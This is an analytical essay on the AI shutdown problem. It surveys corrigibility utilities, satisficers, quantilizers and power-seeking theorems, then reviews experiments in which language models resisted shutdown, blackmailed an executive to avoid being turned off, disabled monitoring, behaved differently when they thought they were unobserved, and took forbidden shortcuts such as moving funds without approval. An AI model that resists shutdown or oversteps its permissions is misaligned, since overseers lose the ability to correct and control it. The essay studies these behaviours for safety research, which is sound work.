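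A strict ranking like this makes tiny differences matter even more. Almost anything an agent does could change its chance of obeying a future shutdown order by a trillionth, so it would decide every question on those differences and might never get to its task. Soares and colleagues foresaw that an agent instructed to preserve its shutdown behavior "at all costs" could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down, much as Bostrom's agent keeps counting paperclips.

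Strict lexical priority also violates continuity, because no improvement in the task, however likely, can make up for any loss of obedience. Utilities with this feature are called non-Archimedean. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines them with the kind of game in the previous section. The human's instruction includes whether to shut down, and one requirement is that blocking an ordered shutdown is always a dominated option.

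Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also describes a lexicographic ranking but builds it from finite weights. The agent's utility has five parts, which reward, in order of importance, deferring to the human, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The agent maximizes their weighted sum, so it is still an expected-utility maximizer. Because the task's utility is bounded, the designer can weight the other parts heavily enough that no success at the task could outweigh them.

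Suppose the task is worth between −1 and 1, and the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1. Waiting for the human scores +1 for deference and acting without her scores −1, which the weight of 7 turns into a difference of 14. In favor of acting, truthfulness could add at most 8, avoiding irreversible effects 3 and the task 2, for a total of 13. Waiting therefore always scores at least 1 higher.

Nayebi proves that with suitable weights, the agent always defers, preserves the switch and tells the truth in a one-round version of the partially observable off-switch game, even if the human makes mistakes or knows less than the agent. Nayebi's agent would ask before running the older code, which the assistant in the earlier example ran without asking because that was better on average. It would also ask about every minor item, such as a mug or a couch cushion.

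The strict agent lets differences of a trillionth decide its choices. Finite weights avoid this, but they also allow the agent to accept a small risk of acting without permission. If a plan had a one-in-a-million chance of making the agent do so, the deference part would fall by only 0.000014, and a gain of 0.001 on the task would outweigh that. The issue doesn't arise in the one-round game, where the agent only chooses whether to wait.

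In practice, developers would have to train the five parts, and the trained versions would contain errors. Nayebi bounds the chance of failure using two quantities, how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible and the largest error in its learned utility. With the weights above, the bound stays below one in a thousand only if the planning shortfall plus four times the utility error is less than about 0.00043. The utility error must be that small for every possible history, including unusual ones. This is demanding because a maximizer tends to choose plans whose value it overestimates, as the paperclip agent did when it compared a thousand ways of checking its count.

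Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still harm the human, and that an agent can benefit her without being corrigible. *Human Control* (2023) counts a shutdown problem as solved if the human's expected utility is at least zero. Nayebi also meets that standard by adding assumptions, chiefly that the human always switches the agent off whenever that would be better for her than letting it continue.

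### Caring about the request

A seemingly simpler approach is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Thornley doubts that this aversion would be broad or strong enough. Training can penalize an agent for blocking someone's way to the button, but the agent might learn to avoid only that. It could still use misleading arguments, make threats, build a decoy button or create copies of itself that don't respond to the real one. The aversion might also hold throughout training but give way when the agent found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal.

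Soares and colleagues object to such penalties on principle, because the agent would still have a reason to look for ways around them. They compare adding a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Thorstad thinks many agents would violate the assumption without any special training. He describes asking his dog to drop something it has picked up on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but once he has asked, it would rather drop it. Thornley's theorem applies to an agent's preferences when nobody has asked it to shut down. After a request, interfering with the button also means disregarding what people want, and an agent that cares about human preferences won't be indifferent to that.

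How strong an aversion is needed to stop the agent from hiding the button depends on what the agent would gain by hiding it at that moment. Suppose again that staying on is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. When the chance of a press is 1%, an aversion worth 0.01 is enough. Once the operators have asked the agent to shut down and are about to press the button, hiding it might cut their chance of success from 100% to 10%. The aversion would then have to be worth more than 0.9, nearly the full value of staying on.

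The agent won't need an aversion if, as in the off-switch game, it takes the request as a sign that carrying on would be worse than shutting down. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects resistance even then must assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them. He uses the example of his dog, who often disobeys him but "will not eat" him, to show that this is a much stronger assumption than that the agent won't always do what we want.

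He asks a narrower question than Thornley does, which is whether agents would resist a shutdown that could prevent an existential catastrophe. He doesn't assume that resistance is always undesirable in other cases. Even on this narrower question, the First Theorem can't settle the disagreement, because it takes the agent's preferences as given. Thornley also doubts training partly because nobody can yet inspect an AI system and tell how general or strong its aversion is.

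Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar have tried to say more about the preferences that training would produce. In their model, as Thorstad describes it, an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have led to the best behavior in training. The agent then faces an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. For any reward function that favors shutting down, they swap the reward for being off with the reward for some state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, shutting down is no longer its best option under the swapped function. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to have learned a function that favors shutdown.

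Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, much as he objected to counting rearranged values. He thinks current AI systems apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But he accepts that these systems may have had too little practice with shutdown requests, and that training them on many such requests would make them safer.

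## Agents that do not take the maximum

Most proposals for the shutdown button change what an agent wants but still have it choose the option that best satisfies those wants. Designers could instead change the choice rule, which is the first premise of the numbered argument. An agent that doesn't always pick the option with the highest expected utility need not act on a margin of 0.0006, though it might still get the server for another reason.

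### Good enough

A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a threshold. The idea comes from Herbert Simon's work on choice in the 1950s. In the original server example, doing the task directly had an expected utility of 0.9000 and buying a server first had one of 0.9006. Suppose the agent could also steal a server, which is riskier and has an expected utility of 0.8700.

| Threshold | Options that pass | What the satisficer does |
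|---|---|---|
| 0.8500 | All three | Any of them |
| 0.8900 | Do the task directly, buy | Either |
| 0.9003 | Buy | Buys every time |
| 0.9500 | None | The rule gives no answer |

With the lowest threshold, the satisficer is indifferent among all three options, so the rule permits the theft but doesn't require it. A maximizer would never steal the server, because two other options have higher expected utility. The satisficer's behavior depends on how it picks among acceptable options. If it picks at random, it steals a third of the time. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, and its search starts with ordinary plans, it will probably just do the task.

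The third row shows that a satisficer can also act on a tiny gain. Its threshold falls between 0.9000 and 0.9006, so it buys the server as reliably as a maximizer would. A difference that small changes a satisficer's choice only when it determines whether an option meets the threshold.

Because the threshold applies to expected utility, a satisficer can stop checking its work. If it values each paperclip at 1 and has a threshold of 9, it can stop once it is 90% sure that it has made ten. A maximizer whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips would go on checking, for the same reason as Bostrom's agent with its million. But a satisficer may also accept a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips, because the expected utility is 10, above its threshold, even though the gamble nearly always produces nothing.

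### A satisficer that turns into a maximizer

In the 2011 LessWrong post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Stuart Armstrong argued that a satisficer would have no objection to turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer with the same utility function does at least as well, on average, as a satisficer in the same position. So if any plan reaches the satisficer's threshold, becoming a maximizer will normally reach it too, provided that the change uses few resources and nobody punishes the agent for it. Rewriting a few lines of code may also be easier than working out a good plan. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have blocked every version of this change.

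The title overstates the argument. A satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no reason to prefer becoming a maximizer, because staying as it is would also be acceptable. However, the change may be permanent, and once the agent is a maximizer it would act on any gain, however small. If it had a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing the change at each decision, there would be a 63% chance that it became a maximizer within 1,000 decisions.

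A satisficer can sometimes reach its threshold only by changing how it will choose later. One of Armstrong's readers imagined a satisficer on a game show, with a threshold of nine paperclips. If it loses a coin toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, the host offers nine and, if it turns those down, ten. The satisficer knows that it would accept the nine, so it expects an average of 8.5, which is below its threshold. A maximizer would hold out for ten and average 9. The satisficer can therefore reach its threshold only if it makes sure, before the toss, that it will refuse the first offer. It could do this by turning itself into a maximizer or by committing itself to refusing that offer, which would be a much smaller change.

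### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a rule for choosing actions that limits harmful ones even when they rank first. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her work on "quantilizers", which she presented at a workshop in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as how likely a human would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from those actions in proportion to their base probabilities. When *q* is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer over the actions in that distribution.

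Suppose *q* is 0.01, the base distribution describes how people handle the server task, and seizing a data center ranks first this time.

| Action | Base probability | Expected utility | Maximizer | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize a data center | 0.000001 | 0.9100 | 100% | 0.01% |
| Buy a server | 0.004 | 0.9006 | 0% | 40% |
| Do the task with extra care | 0.2 | 0.9003 | 0% | 59.99% |
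| Do the task directly | 0.795999 | 0.9000 | 0% | 0% |

The first two actions together have a base probability of 0.004001, so both fit within the best 1%. The quantilizer fills the remaining 0.005999 with part of the third action's probability. It then divides each probability by 0.01 so that they add up to one.

That division gives the bound. Let *D*(*a*) be the base probability of action *a* and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. An action wholly inside the best fraction ends up with *D*(*a*)/*q*, an action on the boundary ends up with no more than that, and every other action ends up with zero. Therefore

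$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

and no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Seizing the data center has a base probability of one in a million, so the quantilizer does it at most once in 10,000 choices. The maximizer does it every time it ranks first.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the margin. Seizing the data center could beat the next option by a billionth or by half the utility scale, and the quantilizer would still do it at most once in 10,000 choices. Like argmax, the quantilizer uses only the order of the expected utilities, so a tiny gain can still move an action into the best fraction, but ranking first no longer guarantees that the agent will take the action.

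The same limit applies to any harm that the designers forgot to include in the utility function. Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the bound by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

According to MIRI, relying on a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the base distribution, and with *q* = 0.01, at most 100 times as much. If seizing the data center causes 1,000 units of harm and no other action causes any, the expected harm is 0.001 units for the base distribution, 0.1 for the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01, and 1,000 for the maximizer.

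No other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a rule took some action with a probability above *D*(*a*)/*q*, all the harm might lie in that one action, and the guarantee would fail. So *D*(*a*)/*q* is the highest probability any action can have. Within that limit, a quantilizer maximizes expected utility by giving the highest-ranked actions their full *D*(*a*)/*q* until the probabilities add up to one.

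Taylor's rule also addresses Armstrong's argument that handing control to a maximizer may be an excellent way to reach a threshold, because a quantilizer has no threshold to reach. If people would build such a maximizer once in ten million tasks, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 100,000.

### Where the bound stops helping

A one-in-10,000 chance per choice becomes a large risk if the agent makes many choices. After 10,000 choices, the quantilizer has about a 63% chance of having seized a data center at least once, compared with about 1% for the people whose actions it samples.

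The bound gives less protection against harm that takes several steps. Suppose a takeover needs three steps, and people take each one 1 time in 100, independently of the others. People would complete all three once in a million attempts. But the bound lets the quantilizer take each step 100 times as often as people do, which is every time. If each step ranks first when the agent reaches it, even by a billionth, the agent is certain to complete the takeover.

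Designers could limit the chance of the takeover to 1 in 10,000 by having the agent rank whole plans instead of single steps, but this would make the agent less useful. Suppose it plays 1,000 games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and gets that much utility. People name numbers at random, averaging 0.5. The agent averages 0.99 if it picks from the best 2% of numbers in each game, but only about 0.52 if it picks from the best 2% of complete plans for all 1,000 games, because nearly every random plan has an average close to 0.5.

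The base distribution also has to be good. If one person in 100 would commit fraud to finish the task, and fraud has the highest expected utility, the quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 always commits fraud. MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when the guarantee holds. The designer really wants *U* + *I*, where *U* is the reward written into the agent and *I* is everything the designer left out. Suppose that people's demonstrations average at least −*k* on *I*, and that *I* is never higher than *c*. The quantilizer's true performance is then at least

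$$E_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c$$

If the missing part can only make things worse, *c* is zero. With *k* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.01, the designer then loses at most 0.1. But if the missing part can also add up to 1, the guarantee falls by a further 99. This is because the demonstrations might include terrible actions along with others whose unlisted benefits offset the harm on average, and the quantilizer could pick the terrible actions without the beneficial ones.

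If *I*, the missing part, has no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation of people gives any guarantee. If the possible harm from *I* is limited but the possible good is not, either maximizing *U* or imitating people gives a better guarantee than any strategy in between.

### Three games with the wrong reward

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games, each with a flawed reward. In the first, a car between two hills is meant to reach a finish line but is rewarded for being far to the right. In the second, a simulated hopping robot is meant to move forward but is rewarded for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer doesn't want.

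Agents trained to maximize these rewards exploited their flaws. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned over and fell, and the pinball player trapped the ball. Carey trained the quantilizers to imitate only the highest-scoring human games, drawn from 901 recordings for the car, 3,835 for the robot and 380 for pinball. In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better than the maximizers by the designer's real standard.

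Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the recordings. The hopping robot improved substantially when *q* was 0.01, which would mean learning from about 38 recordings. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitators. Pinball was the only game that met the conditions for the theoretical guarantee, so meeting them didn't lead to better results here. The experiments are decent evidence that quantilizers avoid exploiting a bad reward in small games, but much weaker evidence that they outperform a good imitator.

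Nobody has an established way to build such an agent for open-ended tasks. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. LessWrong also lists similar later work, including Vanessa Kosoy's "quantilal control" for Markov decision processes and Jobst Heitzig's "aspiration-based designs".

In an exchange in Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI systems calls training quantilizers an open problem and instead proposes diminishing marginal utility, which is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Suppose utility is the square root of the agent's resources. With 100 units, the agent has a utility of 10. A revolt with an even chance of 225 units or nothing has an expected utility of 7.5, so the agent stays loyal, whereas an agent that valued every unit equally would revolt. Risk aversion makes big gambles less attractive,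 but the argument still applies to small, safe gains, because either agent would take one more unit if it could do so safely.

### Rules that can be retargeted

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, argue that giving up argmax weakens the case for power-seeking less than one might expect. They extend Turner's earlier theorem, which covered only optimal policies, to satisficers and many other decision rules.

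These rules share a property called "retargetability". Suppose an agent's choice falls in one of two sets of outcomes, a small set *A* and a larger set *B*. The agent's rule is retargetable from *A* to *B* if some way of swapping the utilities of outcomes turns every variant of the utility function for which the rule favors *A* into one for which it favors *B*. If there are *n* such swaps and they never produce the same variant twice, each variant that favors *A* leads to *n* different variants that favor *B*, so at least *n* times as many variants favor *B* as favor *A*.

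The main illustration comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. The table compares four rules: a maximizer; a satisficer, which picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 3; a "Boltzmann" agent, which is more likely to pick better outcomes but does not always pick the best; and an agent that picks the worst outcome.

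| Utility of dying | Arrangements | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives | Boltzmann agent survives | Minimizer survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 0.7% | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% | Over 99.9% | 0% |

Averaged over the six arrangements, each of these agents survives two-thirds of the time, as would an agent that ignored utility and picked an outcome at random. The rules depend only on how much utility each outcome has, so by symmetry each outcome comes up equally often across all the arrangements, and two of the three require survival. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the tendency holds for every rule that depends only on expected utilities, provided that the larger set contains copies of the smaller one.

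The satisficer's tendency to favor survival is weaker than the paper's caption suggests. According to the caption, each rule strictly favors survival in two-thirds of the arrangements, but the paper's figures for the satisficer show this in only two of six, with ties in the other four. The theorem still holds, because no arrangement makes the satisficer favor death.

The average survival rates do not depend on the size of the gains. If we change the utilities to 10, 9.999 and 0, the maximizer's and satisficer's columns stay the same, even though a difference of 0.001 decides whether the maximizer survives. The Boltzmann agent barely responds to so small a difference, so it now survives about half the time in the first two rows. All the averages are still two-thirds because the tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes that require survival. Only some of the rules turn a tiny margin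 into a certain choice.

The same reasoning applies to resources, and a satisficer can be more likely than a maximizer to acquire them. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 plans that pass a satisficer's threshold involve getting an extra server, but the best plan without one is slightly better than any of those 900. A maximizer would never get the server, while a satisficer that picks at random from the 1,000 plans would get it 90% of the time.

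Turner and Tadepalli's result for quantilizers covers only a uniform base distribution, in which every available outcome is equally likely. Taylor's proposal depends on the base distribution being far from uniform. If the base distribution is human behavior, and people resist shutdown one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 will resist at most 1% of the time, however its utilities are rearranged. Its behavior can't be retargeted toward resistance, so the theorem doesn't apply. A quantilizer that drew evenly from every possible outcome would lose this safety, which comes from the trusted distribution.

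### What an agent has to be able to reach

A rule can be retargeted only toward outcomes that the agent can bring about. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a learning algorithm, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so no reward for the items it carried at the end could train it to leave.

Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms. The first room has a key, and there is a sword farther on. If the agent gets more reward for the key than for the sword, it may stay where it is. If the two rewards are swapped, it will leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be easier to retarget in this way, and speculate that advanced training would therefore produce agents that seek power under most reward functions. This argument depends on an agent's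 ability to find and reach distant outcomes, which it could have without calculating tiny margins accurately.

It also matters whether the agent chooses outcomes or only movements. Driving to a random destination requires keeping the car on the road, but turning the wheel at random does not. In Pac-Man, an agent that picks a random ending and works toward it will usually have to survive, while one that presses random buttons will probably die early.

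Turner and Tadepalli say they have not proved that anyone will build a dangerous agent. They exclude systems whose decisions can't be retargeted and don't count it as a problem if an aligned system protects itself for our benefit. Thorstad's objection to counting rearranged values applies to satisficers as much as to maximizers.

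## Shutdown tests on language models

Developers train language models to predict text, and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The models don't contain an explicit argmax rule, a satisficer's threshold or a quantilizer's cutoff, so experiments are needed to find out whether they act on small instrumental gains. Researchers have run many experiments in which a model could protect or finish its task by avoiding shutdown, taking resources or breaking a rule.

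### What a maximizer would do

If a model is a maximizer, its choice should flip when the margin of resisting shutdown changes sign, as with Bostrom's calculator of pi, and making a positive margin larger should have no further effect. Rewording the situation should have no effect at all if it leaves the stakes alone. A proposition in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes this last prediction precise: a maximizer's best action can change only if there is a change in what it can do, what it gets or what it believes. Giving it a budget that it can't spend, for example, should make no difference. (Ties are an exception, since the wording could affect which of the tied options the agent picks.)

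Wording usually carries information, and an order to stop is evidence of what the operator wants. That evidence gives a model that maximizes only task success no reason to stop, but it lowers the value of continuing for a model whose goals include following instructions. So if an instruction changes a model's behavior, we can infer that the model isn't maximizing task success alone. It might still be maximizing something else, following instructions out of habit, or imitating obedient assistants in its training text.

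### Math problems and a shutdown script

The best-known test comes from Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research, who first released their results in 2025. As Thorstad describes it, they asked thirteen models to solve math problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, each model got a message that the next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

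Instructing the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when also told to comply even if this interfered with its current task, and 2% of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

A model that cared only about solving problems would have ignored all these instructions. Suppose instead that it values each solved problem at 1 and obedience at *w*, and that two problems are left. It always resists if *w* is below 2 and never does if *w* is above 2. A firmer instruction could raise *w* above 2, which would explain a fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero. It would not explain a rate of 72%, because a strict maximizer makes the same decision whenever it faces the same choice with the same beliefs, unless its best options are tied. Otherwise, something must vary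 between runs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the variation could be in how a model reads the instruction, what it expects to happen or how it decides.

The test also provides little evidence about small gains, because shutdown would have prevented the models from solving any of the remaining problems, which was most of what a model with that task could value. Thorstad adds that resisting did no significant harm, that this was a single study of a single task, and that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance that continued despite the instructions.

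Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, since the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown. In their 2025 follow-up, which Thorstad also discusses, they specified that allowing shutdown took priority and told three models to do so by continuing to request the next problem. None of the models then resisted, even when told that the shutdown would wipe the model and that a newer one would replace it. All three also complied every time the order to shut down came after they had submitted their answers.

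That last result is evidence against a drive to survive for its own sake, which would persist after the work was done. It is consistent with instrumental reasoning, because a maximizer whose only goal was to submit its answers would also have had nothing to gain by staying on. Even when the clearer instructions worked, the models may have identified shutdown as an obstacle but given the instructions more weight.

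Palisade reported a different effect of wording, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026). Models resisted shutdown more when they were told that they would never run again. A model that wants only to finish its current problems would not care what happens to it afterward. The extra resistance could come from a preference for continuing to exist, or from the many stories in which a machine under threat of deletion fights back. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

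Chin also reports Palisade's suggestion that training might be responsible. Reinforcement learning on math and coding rewards a model for getting the right answer, so it may also reward working around obstacles. A model could then have a habit of getting past obstacles, including shutdown scripts, without comparing the expected utilities of its options.

### Blackmail, and a break-in

Anthropic's blackmail experiments, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, gave models a much more harmful way to resist shutdown. In Chin's summary, each of 16 models from several companies had an ordinary business task and access to a fictional company's email. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down later that day. Several models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown.

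The researchers deliberately removed the less harmful options. This affects how the result bears on the numbered argument, because the third premise requires the instrumental act to beat every alternative. In an ordinary office, a model might do better by asking for a delay or handing its work to somebody else, and blackmail could then have a negative margin even for a model whose only goal was its task. The experiment shows that some models will choose a harmful act when it is the only one that serves their goal, but not how small an advantage would be enough.

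An instruction not to blackmail anyone or leak information reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. Claude was also much more likely to attempt blackmail when it reasoned in writing that the situation was real rather than a test. This difference is compatible with maximizing expected utility, because a maximizer gains nothing by threatening an executive it believes is fictional. It is also compatible with a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking.

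Chin reports that Anthropic has since lowered Claude's blackmail rate in the same scenario from 65% to 19% by training it on examples of safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI. Chin also reports that more recent Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Anthropic's researchers found other misconduct, such as secretly tampering with code, in different high-pressure tests, so a low score on this test may not carry over to others.

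In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Understanding the scorer would be an instrumental goal, but we can't tell from this how much the agents expected to gain or whether they would have done the same for a much smaller gain.

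### Changing what the shortcut is worth

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to testing the size of the gain. They gave ten models seven realistic office and engineering tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team is running out of money for cloud services. The model can cut usage and request more funds, or it can move credits from another team without the required approval. In another, the model can disable the controls that are about to shut down a training run.

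Each task came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for a total of 210 runs per version. After each run, software checked the files and accounts to see whether the model had taken the shortcut. The counts below are calculated from the published totals and differences.

| Version | Runs with the shortcut | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
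| Baseline with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline with critical stakes | 4 | 1.9% |
| Critical stakes and a threat to the model's existence | 3 | 1.4% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions that permitted the shortcut, which differed only in whether it was useful. The models almost never took it when it was useless, so usefulness seems to have been part of the reason when they did. This effect is in the direction the argmax argument predicts.

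The size of the response fits the argument less well. When the official route was blocked, only the shortcut could finish the task, so a maximizer that cared only about finishing would have taken it whenever it could. The models took it in fewer than one run in five. In the cloud-services task, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked route, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some of the other models may have looked for a shortcut and failed to find one, so not every unfinished task is evidence of restraint.

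Raising the stakes to "critical" had no effect. If the word multiplies the value of every outcome, including obeying the rules, by the same factor, a maximizer's choice shouldn't change. But a model that ignored the stakes would give the same result. Emphasis did seem to matter in an earlier test that Chin describes. Apollo Research found that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of runs after strong instructions to pursue its goal, and in fewer than 1% without them.

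When the official route was open, the models completed the task in 98.9% of valid runs, so the shortcut could add little, perhaps only some saved time. This baseline is the closest these experiments come to testing an epsilon gain. The models took the shortcut 1.9% of the time when it was forbidden and 8.1% when it was permitted. Nobody measured whether the shortcut, after accounting for its risks, was slightly better or slightly worse than the official route, so we don't know what a strict maximizer would have done.

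A small follow-up compared ways to discourage shortcuts in two Gemini models, which had accounted for two-thirds of all the shortcuts. With the official route blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18. A maximizer might well have changed its choice when given this new option. But reminding the models of the policy also reduced the figure to 4 of 18, although the policy was already in the files and the reminder didn't make the shortcut any less useful. Perhaps the models hadn't read the policy or had forgotten it. In the main experiment, however, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues confirmed 83 cases in which a model took a shortcut to complete its task, and in 69 of them the model had first opened the policy or another document that stated the limit.

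The gain also changes when no future rounds remain. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) describes a game in which a model with purely instrumental reasons to avoid oversight should have stopped reacting to it in the last round, when oversight no longer threatened the model's performance. One model instead became much more sensitive to oversight in that round. A maximizer whose utility depended only on the game wouldn't do this, but a model that had learned a general aversion to certain words or situations might.

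### The same numbers in two roles

Do models resist replacement more when the replacement is only slightly better? Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace an AI system with a new one whose average benchmark score was higher, by anywhere from almost nothing to five percentage points. Each model judged 1,000 such cases twice, once as the existing system and once as its proposed replacement.

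A model that wanted the best system for the company should give the same answer whether it plays the existing system or the replacement. It might turn down a small improvement because switching is a nuisance, but it should then do so in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model voted to keep the existing system when playing it and to replace it when playing the replacement. Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning, did this in 77.7% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 61.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Most models did it more than 40% of the time.

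These reversals were most common when the improvement was below two points and became rarer as it grew. Models often cited the risk or expense of switching, which the case hadn't mentioned, when they played the existing system, but dismissed the same concerns when they played the replacement.

The pattern somewhat resembles the behavior of a maximizer with an interest in its own survival. If a model valued staying in service as much as two points of performance, it would keep itself when the replacement was 1.9 points better and give way when it was 2.1 points better, so a small difference would flip its choice, as argmax requires. But the wording also varied between cases and had large effects of its own. Describing the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the existing system lowered the reversal rate of one Qwen model from 76.6% to 67.9%. Telling the model to accept replacement lowered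 the rate to 32.1%. The fine-tuning description might matter to an agent that saw the new system as a continuation of itself, so even that change isn't purely one of wording.

It is also hard to tell from the experiment whether a model is preserving itself or playing a role. Migliarini and colleagues asked the models to judge the same cases as a neutral outsider. When the improvement was small, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b usually gave the same verdict as an outsider as it did as the existing system, which was to keep that system. At small margins, then, this model departed from the neutral verdict mainly when it answered as the proposed replacement, which had no existing position to protect. An assistant that argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it would do the same. Across the models with the highest reversal rates, however, the verdicts given as the existing system differed more from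 the neutral verdict than those given as the replacement.

In a second set of cases, keeping the existing system was more harmful because it was a known security risk that wrote more malicious or vulnerable code. Three of the six models tested reversed themselves more often than before, and three did so less often. A low reversal rate isn't always reassuring. In tests with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to be replaced by models with lower scores, which suggests deference to any challenger more than careful weighing of the evidence.

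### Newer models and the wording of the order

Newer models show less resistance in shutdown tests, but the results still depend heavily on how the order is delivered. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks. They tested seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording. The models could use a tool to check whether the request carried the trusted operator's signature.

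Across 63,000 trials, models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified), 3.6% on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2) and 1.4% in recordings of real developers' sessions. The rates were much higher in an earlier round without signatures. The researchers also hid stop requests in files and query results that the models had to read. The correct response was to ignore these requests. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

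| Model | Didn't stop, signature check available | Didn't stop, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

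An agent that wanted only what its operator wanted could also ignore an unsigned request. Suppose finishing the task is worth 1 if the request is fake, ignoring a genuine request is worth −3, and stopping is worth 0. If the request is genuine with probability *p*, the expected value of carrying on is (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 25%. A valid signature would raise *p* to nearly 1 and make the agent stop. Fable 5's drop from 23% to zero and its refusal to stop for hidden requests are both consistent with this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely resisted a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the hidden ones, so its good score may reflect a tendency to obey any text that looks like an order.

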